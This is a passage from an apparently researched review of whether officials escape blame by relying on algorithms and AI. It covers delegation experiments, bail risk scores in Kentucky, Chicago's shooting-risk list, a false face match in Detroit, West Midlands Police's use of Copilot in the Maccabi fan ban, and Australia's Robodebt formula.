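Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a way to calculate each player's responsibility for an unfair split, as the player's share of the increase in its probability. Let *α* be the proportion of dictators who choose the unfair split, *δ* the proportion who delegate, and *β* the proportion of delegates who then choose the unfair split. Before anyone acts, the probability of an unfair split is *α* + *δβ*. With the actual choices in the experiment, the calculation runs as follows:

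1. The starting probability is 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40 = 0.394.
2. The dictator delegates, and the probability rises to 0.400, an increase of 0.006.
3. B chooses the unfair split, and the probability rises to 1, an increase of 0.600.
4. The dictator's share of the total increase is 0.006 ÷ 0.606, or about 1 per cent. B's share is about 99 per cent.

Of the 5.27 points the Cs took from the two players, 1.31 came from the dictator, or about 25 per cent. Bartling and Fischbacher's own version of the calculation, which uses people's beliefs about how others would play, assigns the dictator only 2 per cent of the responsibility. The measure still explained 42 per cent of the variation in punishment across the games, more than measures based on unequal outcomes (21 per cent) or unkind intentions (29 per cent).

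Resentment of the 9 points may explain part of the gap. When the dictator chose the unfair split directly, B lost 0.75 points despite having done nothing. A dictator who delegated lost 0.56 points more than that, perhaps for not guaranteeing a fair split when they could have.

The measure works badly when the delegate is a machine. It assigns no responsibility to chance, so a dictator who uses the die bears either all of it or none. In that version, 33 per cent of dictators chose the unfair split and 39 per cent delegated, so the starting probability of an unfair split was about 0.49. Delegating to the die lowered it to 0.40, so by this calculation the dictator was blameless. If other dictators had chosen the unfair split less often, bringing the starting probability below 0.40, the same act would have made the dictator fully responsible. The Cs held the dictator partly responsible.

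### Delegates who have no choice

People may shift blame even to someone who could not have prevented the harm. Bartling and Fischbacher describe an experiment by Lucas Coffman (2011) in which a dictator could keep $10 directly or take it from an intermediary, who then had nothing left to share with the recipient. Observers punished the dictator less for going through the intermediary. Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman (2013) also found that dictators could shift blame to a powerless intermediary, even though delegating ruled out a fair outcome.

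These results matter for systems in which the person at the end of the process has nothing to decide. Applicants for home care in Australia, for example, may direct some of their anger at the delegate who signs the decision instead of at the minister. The delegate may then protect the minister from blame more than the software does.

### When a machine does the work

In 2017 the German airline Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system when it faced complaints about higher fares after its main domestic rival went bankrupt. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid blame this way, with 149 participants at a German university.

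Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count towards another participant's pay. For some participants the delegate was another person, and for others it was a program that the researchers had set to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or lower the first participant's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

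People gave some reward even for failure, so the experiment measured leniency more than punishment:

| Whose answer was wrong | Average reward, person available as delegate | Average reward, machine available as delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 7.29 | 8.53 |
| The delegate's | 8.26 | 12.96 |
| *p*-value of the difference | 0.559 | 0.041 |

Delegating to a machine raised the reward after a bad outcome by a statistically significant 4.43 units, while delegating to a person raised it by 0.97 units, which was not significant. Significance in only one case does not show that the two effects differ, and the researchers did not test the difference directly. A rough calculation from their published figures puts it at about 3.5 units with a standard error of about 2.7, so a gap this size could easily arise by chance.

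Rewards for delegating to the machine were also about 3 units higher after a good outcome, although the increase was not significant. Participants may have approved of using the program whether or not it succeeded. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a person.

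The participants did not take advantage of whatever protection from blame the machine offered. About 56 per cent delegated to the machine and 46 per cent to a person, but the difference was not significant. Those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were more likely to delegate, whether to the machine or to a person, which suggests that they were trying to get the right answer.

### When an algorithm only gives advice

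Most public systems that affect individuals leave the formal decision to an official. In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) asked Americans about a fictional judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone, and in others the judge followed or rejected a recommendation from an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both.

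In the first study, which pooled two samples totalling 2,765 people, the judge who followed the algorithm's recommendation received about 9 per cent more blame than a judge who decided alone. If algorithms provide cover, that judge should have received less. The judge who rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver received about 6 per cent more. These effects were small, and advice from a probation officer had similar effects. In the second study, with 1,423 people, neither following nor rejecting the algorithm made a significant difference to blame.

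The fear that judges will feel bound by a high risk score assumes that they would be blamed much more for ignoring it than for following it. Neither study found such a large difference. Respondents blamed the algorithm when it gave bad advice, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. However, they were reading a short story, with no newspaper or election opponent pointing out that the judge had ignored a warning. Some respondents did react as the cover argument predicts. When the judge rejected the advice, those who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more than those who trusted experts least.

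Ozer and colleagues suggest that a judge who follows an algorithm can look like they are abdicating the duty to decide. In the second study, people who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and people who said this blamed the judge more. The researchers estimated that this belief accounted for about 66 per cent of the effect of agreeing with the algorithm on blame.

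That estimate is weak. The overall effect of agreeing was not significant, so the 66 per cent is a share of an effect that may be zero. The researchers also controlled what people read about the judge but not what they concluded about abdication, so someone already angry about the death might say afterwards that the judge should have thought harder. The researchers warn that the result is not very robust.

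*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) found that advice can reduce punishment for selfish behavior. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from a person or from GPT-4, a large language model released in 2023. Another 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker.

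Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.34 on someone who had followed advice to be selfish, and 6.12 on someone who had been selfish after advice to be generous. Following selfish advice reduced punishment by about 20 per cent, and ignoring generous advice increased it by about 13 per cent. The source of the advice made almost no difference. After selfish advice, evaluators spent 4.33 points if it came from the AI and 4.35 if it came from a person.

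The evaluators judged selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but did not punish them more. An experiment that measured only judgments of responsibility would have suggested that an AI adviser protects people from blame less than a human adviser does.

### Errors and discrimination by public bodies

Experiments on government agencies also have conflicting results. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less when AI had made the decision or helped an official make it. They assigned more blame when told how deserving the victim was, so publicity about a sympathetic victim may offset some of the reduction in blame.

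Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found that their 2,483 respondents in the Netherlands held a public organisation no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by its staff.

The difference may come from the kind of harm. People may regard an administrative error as bad luck, but expect an agency to check in advance for discrimination. It may also come from the country, since a recent national scandal over fraud checks on childcare benefits may have made the Dutch less willing to accept an algorithm as an excuse. Neither experiment tested these explanations, and nobody seems to have presented the same scenario to people in both countries.

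The Dutch result also appears to conflict with work by Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, who found that discrimination by an algorithm causes less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. But outrage and responsibility are different reactions. People may be less angry because they do not think an algorithm hates anyone, and still expect the organisation to answer for what happened. Weaker outrage could still help officials by making a public controversy less likely. Machines can sometimes provoke strong outrage too, and *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) mentions people who attacked self-driving cars after one had killed a pedestrian.

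Using an outside developer may protect an agency from blame more than using a machine does. Alon-Barkat and colleagues found that citizens assigned more responsibility to the organisation when it had built the algorithm itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), adding a developer to a story about harm from AI lowered people's ratings of the human user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. Both results suggest that people shift responsibility more readily from one person or organisation to another than from a person to a machine.

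This differs from the English experiment on street maintenance, in which hiring a private contractor did not reduce the blame placed on politicians. One possible reason is that residents see a road contractor as doing the council's ordinary work, but credit a software company with expertise the agency lacks.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI colleague

People may blame an official more for harm caused while working with an AI than for harm caused while working with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, described a bank employee and a teammate who process loans together and cause harm, such as discrimination against applicants. The stories did not show which of them was at fault. Across four studies with about 1,800 participants, people assigned the employee between 7 and 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point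 scale, when the teammate was an AI. This held even when they had to imagine being the employee.

The researchers suggest that people see an AI as having little autonomy, because it works within limits that others have set, and so blame the human who could have questioned it. If so, the effect may weaken as people get used to AI agents that plan and act for themselves. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and all the stories were about banks.

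These results show that people assign less of the responsibility for a shared mistake to an AI than to a human colleague. A department that replaces a two-person panel with one caseworker and a model may therefore leave the caseworker more exposed to blame. The results do not show whether an employee who uses AI is blamed more than one who works alone, because nobody in the stories worked alone.

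Making an AI seem more human can shift blame from the organization using it to the AI. In an experiment reported in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants read about harms such as software putting racist labels on photographs. Some versions gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more and, when they had to divide the blame, blamed the company less. A government chatbot with a name and a friendly manner might therefore protect the agency from blame better than an anonymous score would.

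### Why the results differ

The clearest pattern is that people excuse someone more for giving up a decision than for taking advice on it:

| Experiment | What the person relied on | Result compared with acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | Another person, who made the choice | 69% less punishment |
| Bartling and Fischbacher | A die, which settled the choice | 36% less punishment |
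| Feier and colleagues | A program, which did the task | 52% more reward after a failure |
| Leib and colleagues | Selfish advice from a person or an AI | 20% less punishment |
| Ozer and colleagues | An algorithm's recommendation | Slightly more blame, or no significant change |

The comparison is rough because the experiments used different scales and different kinds of wrongdoing. But it makes sense that advice would reduce blame less, since a person who takes advice could have refused it. Arnestad and co-authors similarly found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake when a manual mode is available.

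The role of the decision-maker probably explains why advice reduced blame in one experiment and not in the other. A student dividing points with a charity has no special duty to think independently, so bad advice is a fair excuse, but a judge's job is to exercise judgement. Officials who decide on benefits or detention are closer to the judge, so the games with points may overstate how much a recommendation protects them. Leib and colleagues also showed each evaluator every combination of advice and behaviour, which may have made evaluators pay more attention to the advice than they would when judging a single case.

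Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question. If respondents must divide a fixed amount of blame, any blame they assign to the machine leaves less for everyone else. If they rate each party separately, they can blame both the machine and the official, as they did in the study of the judge, so blaming an algorithm need not mean excusing the people behind it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that such blame can help investigators. For example, an employee who complains that "the system wouldn't let me do otherwise" may be pointing to a manager's decision to remove the employee's discretion.

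### What the person delegating feels

People may also delegate to escape their own sense of responsibility, even if nobody else will judge them. Hüholt and Szech asked participants to choose between two real charitable donations, one for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants gained nothing from either choice, and no one could punish or reward them. They could make the choice themselves or delegate it without learning the result.

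In a first study of 800 people, mostly students, 17 per cent of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with 6.75 per cent of those who could delegate to another participant. In larger German and American samples, the figures were 27.8 and 18.3 per cent. When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, people delegated more often to the AI and less often to a person. Those who delegated reported feeling less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI. This fits Danaher's idea that a machine can relieve people of painful choices without passing the distress to someone else.

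This kind of relief may encourage worse behaviour when the person delegating stands to gain. Leib and colleagues cite research in which people cheated more for money when they delegated the task to an AI. They cheated most when they gave it a goal or chose its training data, and less when they had to write explicit rules. Similarly, an official who tells a model to reduce spending does not have to state an intention to refuse certain claims, as they would if they wrote a formula to do so.

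But people who want to share responsibility do not always prefer a machine. Leib and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced managers with that motive preferred advice from people. A human adviser can appear at an inquiry and admit to having recommended the decision, which an algorithm cannot do.

In the donation experiment, about 44 per cent of the students who delegated to the AI gave as a reason that it would make a better decision, compared with about 4 per cent of those who delegated to a person. Hüholt and Szech had told the students nothing about the AI's quality, and it was a neural network trained to imitate other participants' choices. In the larger samples, people who could delegate to the AI rated its abilities at 2.81 on a five-point scale when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people persuade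 themselves that a machine is competent because they would rather not decide. An official who says that a model is more accurate than the staff may sincerely believe it, but partly for this reason.

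## Whether judges and police follow machines for protection

Court records show how officials behave when a mistake could damage their careers, which experiments with invented stories cannot. But records rarely show why an official made a decision, so researchers look for places where a recommendation changed and little else did. Kentucky nearly met that condition in 2011, when the state began recommending how judges should act on the risk levels they could already see for each defendant.

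### Kentucky adds a recommendation

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. The state used a simple statistical score based on 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a previous violent conviction added 1. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

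Within a day of an arrest, a court employee phoned a judge and described the case. The employee could mention the risk level but did not give the points. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must deposit to leave jail. Albright calls release without this requirement "lenient bail".

In June 2011, after Kentucky's jails and prisons had filled up over a decade, a new state law recommended lenient bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the risk score was calculated. Judges could still require money bail if they gave a reason.

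The legislature's cut-off was far more lenient than the judges had been. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had granted lenient bail in only 32 per cent. To match the judges' existing practice, the cut-off would have had to be 3 points instead of 13.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, before and after the law. The rate of lenient bail in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, a relative increase of about 50 per cent. There was no similar rise in high-risk cases. Albright excluded offences for which the same law directed police to stop making arrests, because their disappearance from the courts could have distorted the result.

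The second comparison was between defendants on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points poses almost the same risk as one with 14, but after June 2011 only the first came with a recommendation. Judges had treated the two differently even before the law, partly because they heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other. The gap in lenient bail rates was 6.5 percentage points before the law and 12.7 afterwards. The recommendation therefore seems to have added 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40 per cent over the 16 per cent rate for defendants with 14 points.

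Even this figure may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have been reacting to a level they would not previously have heard. To estimate how often this happened, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points. The recommendation itself increased lenient bail by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off.

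Another check was limited to people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these people were low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. This is hard to explain if recommendations affect judges only by adding information about the defendant.

### The same prediction, a different decision

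Albright suggests that the recommendation made it less damaging for judges when someone they released committed a crime or missed a court date. Being strict is safer for judges because nobody can observe that a detention was needless, and a judge who sets money bail looks wise if the defendant pays it and then misbehaves.

In Albright's model, a defendant given lenient bail misbehaves with probability *m*, and the judge then faces blame *M*. Money bail keeps the defendant in jail with probability *d*, which places a burden *D* on the judge. The judge requires money bail if *d* × *D* is less than *m* × *M*.

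Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 50 per cent and *D* is 6, so that requiring money bail has an expected cost of 3. The recommendation lowers *M* from 16 to 10:

| Chance of misbehaviour (*m*) | Recommendation? | Blame for a bad release (*M*) | Expected blame from release (*m* × *M*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | 16 | 4.0 | Money bail |
| 25% | Yes | 10 | 2.5 | Lenient bail |
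| 40% | No | 16 | 6.4 | Money bail |
| 40% | Yes | 10 | 4.0 | Money bail |

The judge thinks the first defendant is equally dangerous in both rows, but releases them only when the blame is lower. The cut-off for release is a risk of about 19 per cent without the recommendation and 30 per cent with it.

### Other reasons to follow a recommendation

The Kentucky results show that the recommendation changed judges' decisions. They are much weaker evidence that judges wanted protection, because in Albright's formula a judge also becomes more lenient if *D* rises. If the law made judges feel that legislators disapproved of jailing people, *D* might rise from 6 to 10. Money bail would then have an expected cost of 5, and the judge would release the first defendant even if *M* stayed at 16. Bail records can't show whether a judge became more lenient because they feared less blame for releasing people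 or more criticism for jailing them.

Judges may also have followed the recommendation because overriding it took some effort, though they only had to say a few words such as "flight risk" to the employee on the telephone. People often stay with a default option even when changing it is easy, and a judge with a few minutes for each call has more reason than most to do so. Albright did not test this explanation. A state could test it by letting some judges depart from the recommendation without giving a reason. Some judges may also have followed the recommendation simply because it was in a statute and they thought they should respect it.

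If fear of blame was the cause, the recommendation should have had more effect on judges close to an election. Kentucky elects its district judges, but they serve four-year terms and had no regular election during the period Albright studied.

The effect also seems to have faded. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same Kentucky law, which used more than a million cases, found that judges gradually went back to their old habits. The law also led to only a small increase in the number of people who left jail, since some defendants would have paid bail anyway. The fading is more likely if judges briefly went along with a new instruction than if the law permanently lowered the blame for a bad release. However, missed court dates and crime before trial did increase, and judges may have learned that the law protected them less than they had hoped.

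Albright offers anecdotes in support of the blame explanation. Judges in New York City, which has also tried to reform bail, often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In 2021 Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched his risk assessment. These cases show that officials use recommendations to shield themselves from blame and that others attack them for departing from one, but not how often this affects a decision.

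If Kentucky's judges did gain protection from blame, it came mostly from other people. In an interview for McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), Albright said that some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature, which set the recommendation. The legislators accepted some blame so that judges would release more people, unlike the politicians in Weaver's theory, who hand unpopular decisions to someone else. But the legislators did not accept much, because a judge still made each decision and no single legislator had released a particular defendant.

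A paper form can have a similar effect. Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl, who found that officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence and that judges gave longer or shorter sentences when it was wrongly high or low. Albright also cites a study by David Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people facing deportation. Its release rate fell by half after the agency stopped its risk tool from recommending release. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the loss of the recommendation alone.

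### Before an election

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, tested more directly whether judges rely on a machine when they have more to fear. Judges seeking re-election in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

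This is some of the best evidence that officials follow a machine more closely under scrutiny, as they would if they wanted to shift blame. An algorithm does not become more accurate in the weeks before an election, so a wish for accuracy cannot easily explain the change. The extra caution seems to have achieved little, because Angelova and colleagues found hardly any change in how many defendants misbehaved before trial.

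Judges may become harsher before elections whether or not they use an algorithm. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon found in 2004 that Pennsylvania's trial judges gave longer sentences as their elections approached. A judge who wanted to look tough would detain more high-risk defendants, and so would seem to follow the algorithm more closely. The judge would still be avoiding blame, but not by using the algorithm for protection.

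The main finding concerns recommendations to detain, so it fits both judges who want cover and judges who only want to look tough. Recommendations to release would help separate the two explanations. A judge looking for cover should follow these more closely too, because a release that matches a recommendation is easier to defend, while a judge who only wanted to look tough would follow them less.

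### What judges say about scores

Interview evidence on motive is mixed. In a 2021 *Policy Sciences* article, Kathrin Hartmann and Georg Wenzelburger studied how local criminal-justice officials in the United States used risk scores. They expected that officials might value being able to shift blame to an algorithm, but this seemed to matter much less to the officials than feeling better informed. The score gave them a number to reason about when they faced a decision whose outcome they could not foresee.

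This is evidence against the blame-shifting view, though officials have good reason not to tell a researcher that they want to shift blame. The relief they described may also be related to blame. In an experiment by Hüholt and Szech, people who delegated a painful choice felt less responsible for it, even when nobody could punish them. An official may feel better about a decision that comes with a number without consciously planning to use the number as a defence.

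Sino Esthappan found in interviews that some judges cite risk scores selectively to justify harsh decisions, which gives more support to the idea that judges use scores to protect themselves from blame. But a judge who has already decided and then mentions a high score is not following the machine. Surden's fear that judges will defer to a score assumes that the score changes the decision, whereas for these judges it mainly changes how they explain it. Counting how often decisions match scores would not distinguish judges who defer to a score from those who cite it to justify a decision they have already made.

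### Judges who ignore the score

Many judges do not follow risk scores. In 2002 Virginia began giving judges statewide a statistical risk score for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, such as drug offences and theft, with a recommendation that those at low risk be kept out of prison or jail. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges gave shorter sentences to defendants with low scores and longer ones to those with high scores, but the tool did not reduce the overall use of imprisonment or measurably improve public safety.

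Virginia's judges often departed from the tool by being lenient towards young defendants, whom the score tended to rate as high risk because of their age. The simple blame account predicts the opposite, because sparing a young person with a high score leaves a record that the judge ignored a warning. The judges apparently were lenient because they thought youth made a defendant less deserving of punishment. They may also have had less to fear from voters, since Virginia's legislature chooses the state's judges.

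Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing. Pruss reported in 2023 that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and that interviewees called it "useless" and "a waste of time". After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had weakened the tool so much that it mostly suggested when a judge might want more information about a defendant. Counties also had their own practices for background reports, and many judges had heard little about the tool. These factors explained the judges' behavior more than distrust of algorithms did.

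Pennsylvania's judges face voters, so they should have wanted any protection available. But the tool did not recommend a sentence, so a judge could not later claim to have followed it. An opponent was also unlikely to attack a judge for ignoring a tool that few people had heard of.

A judge therefore seems to have the most reason to follow a score for protection from blame when the score comes with a clear recommendation, outsiders can find out about it, and the judge can lose the job. The American evidence broadly fits this pattern, but Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania differ in many other ways. The election study comes closer to isolating the effect of blame, because it compares decisions just before an election with those soon after.

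### Chicago's list of people at risk

Police systems often supply a lead instead of a recommendation, which makes it harder for an officer to say that the machine required an action. One such system, the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List, used a statistical score that estimated who was likely to be involved in a shooting, as either victim or attacker. The Illinois Institute of Technology helped develop it. A 2013 pilot listed 426 people, and later versions scored almost 400,000.

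District commanders and officers relied on the list to decide whom to visit or watch. Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation evaluated the pilot in 2016. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers may have used the list to find suspects. Commanders had received little guidance on other ways to use it.

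Chicago's police department defended the algorithm rather than blaming it, replying that RAND had tested an early version and that newer ones were more accurate. Its leaders had publicly cited the algorithm's list as proof that they knew who was driving the city's violence. They wanted credit for the technology, which gave them a reason to defend it.

The list could even have increased the blame police faced. If someone with a high score shot a neighbour, journalists could ask why the police had not acted on their own warning. A judge can respond to a high score by detaining the defendant, but a police department cannot arrest thousands of people for what they might do.

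People on the list bore most of the consequences. Police visited Robert McDaniel, who had no record of violence, in 2013. He later told The Verge, a technology news site, that gunmen shot him on two occasions because neighbours took the police attention to mean he was an informer. In January 2020 the city's inspector general reported that the department had stopped using the list in November 2019. The inspector general criticised the programme for unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions, but did not assign responsibility to particular officers.

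### A false face match in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop, which he had not committed. The Michigan State Police had run a blurred image from the shop's security camera through face-recognition software, a trained model that ranks photographs by how closely they resemble a given face. The software returned Williams's old driving-licence photograph.

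Relying on the match, a Detroit detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. The contractor picked Williams, and the police used that identification to obtain an arrest warrant. The document that came with the match was marked in capital letters as an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

This warning protected the people who supplied the match more than those who used it. The state police could say they had told the Detroit police to investigate further, but the detective could not claim to have followed a recommendation, because the only instruction on the page was to find more evidence.

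Officials at different levels blamed different things. Williams said that one of the detectives who questioned him looked at the photograph and remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. The police chief, James Craig, blamed sloppy detective work. Craig had defended face recognition and wanted to keep it, so blaming the detectives also protected the technology. He did admit that the software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if police used it alone. His criticism of the investigation was fair, but the department had set the rules under which detectives used the software.

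Williams spent about 30 hours in custody before the police released him, and the county prosecutor later apologised. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000. It also agreed that officers would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or go straight from a match to a photo line-up without other evidence. These terms make it harder for a detective to blame the software for a mistake, because the detective now needs more than a match to take either step.

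### Copilot and the Maccabi ban

The false information that Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, gave West Midlands Police about Maccabi Tel Aviv also passed through several hands. Official inquiries in 2026 showed that the force had begun to favour banning Maccabi's supporters from the match at Aston Villa before the known AI errors reached the people deciding:

- 7 October 2025: police officers briefed Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a council body that advises on safety at sports grounds. According to the minutes, as an MP read them out in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the force preferred a ban "in the absence of intelligence". A police witness replied that officers had told the meeting about information from the Dutch police.
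- 9 October: the group's chair asked the force for a clearer rationale.
- 10 October: the commander in charge replied with a letter about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam. Some of its questionable claims came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs.
- 16 October: the group advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets.
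- 24 October: after public criticism, the group met again and received a longer police report. This was the document that mentioned the match against West Ham that never took place.

The invented match appeared eight days after the original ban, so it cannot have caused the ban. Other AI-generated claims reached the group's chair before the ban. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, found that the police briefing on 16 October did not repeat the errors in the earlier letter, although the commanders would have had them in mind. He concluded in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the threat from Maccabi's supporters, but he found no sign of malign intent.

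The force's report contained other errors besides the match Copilot invented. The force wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been on duty in Amsterdam, but the Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors the number was 1,200. The force also accused Maccabi supporters of throwing members of the public into a river. The Dutch police knew of one person who had gone into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the key claims about Amsterdam had started with a question to Copilot. It did not trace every error to the chatbot, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, called the figure of 5,000 a "professional assumption".

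The force seems to have used Copilot to support a view it already held, much as some of the judges in Esthappan's study cite a score after making up their minds. There is no evidence that anyone used it for protection, which would have required officials to know about it and disclose it. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that its use was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell Guildford about it.

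Guildford's statements support the same conclusion. In December 2025 he told MPs that the West Ham error came from "social media scraping", and in January he attributed it to "one individual doing one Google search", as quoted in The Spectator Australia. Both explanations placed the mistake well below his level, but neither blamed AI. He wrote to correct his evidence only after an officer had told Cooke's inspectors that the error was "an AI hallucination". The MPs concluded that he had not misled them on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence in January. They criticised him for showing so little curiosity about a question they had already asked him in December.

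The advisory group gave the police better protection from blame than the chatbot did. In November 2025 Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, wrote to MPs that accountability and liability for the ban rested with the group and that it was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". Formally he had a point, because the council is responsible for safety certificates. But Cooke found that the police had argued so strongly for a ban that they left the group "little or no option" but to accept it. The police and the group could therefore each hold the other responsible, and could have done so if Copilot had never existed. The Home Affairs Committee criticised the police for failing to check their information and the group for failing to challenge it.

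Maccabi's supporters were affected first, because they could not attend the match. Guildford retired with immediate effect on 16 January 2026 after public pressure to step down (Biddle and Pollard, 2026, *Local UK police chief retires amid Maccabi fan ban row*). Foster said that Guildford had "acted with honour" (Police Professional, *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*). Guildford left with almost £60,000, according to *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026).

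In August 2026, after Guildford had retired, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating him, three serving officers and a member of staff. The IOPC (2026) saw signs that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, the most serious category. It is examining whether Guildford failed to make sure that the report of 24 October was properly checked. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings.

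The IOPC is judging each person by their own part in the decision, which Bovens considers the fairest approach when many people contribute to a decision. It had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence by the time of the announcement, seven months into its investigation. The notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow, and in August the IOPC had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer.

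## Welfare debts and fraud flags in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan

Some welfare agencies have let software send people demands for money that no official had checked, whereas a judge who follows a risk score still has to make the decision. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan both sent such demands, using fixed rules that people had written. The Dutch tax authority used a trained model, but only to choose whose childcare benefits to check. Much of the harm there came from the repayment rules that officials applied afterwards.

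### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme used a simple formula, not AI, as the lawyer Raymond Sun pointed out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

The law set income support according to what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only what an employer had paid over a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department got from one to the other:

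1. The system took the person's yearly pay from tax records.
2. It divided that pay evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared the average with what the person had reported earning in each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported their pay.
5. If the person did not prove it, the department demanded repayment.

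Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lived on unemployment benefit for the second half and correctly reported earning nothing. Their yearly pay was A$26,000, so the system assumed A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. In late 2016 a single person on this benefit received about A$528 a fortnight. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that. An income of A$1,000 would therefore reduce it by A$75 + A$447.60, or about A$523:

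| Per fortnight | First half (working) | Second half (on benefits) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Pay the system assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None | A$528 |
| Benefit the system thought was due | None | A$5 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$523 |

The person owed nothing, but the apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights came to about A$6,794. The department could add a 10 per cent "recovery fee", which would raise the demand to about A$7,473.

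The formula got the yearly total right, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight. If the employer had told the tax office the exact dates of the job, the system would have spread the pay over 13 fortnights instead of 26 and found no debt, but employers often reported the whole financial year. The method worked well enough for people with steady pay all year, but few of them needed benefits.

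### Savings targets and a missing warning

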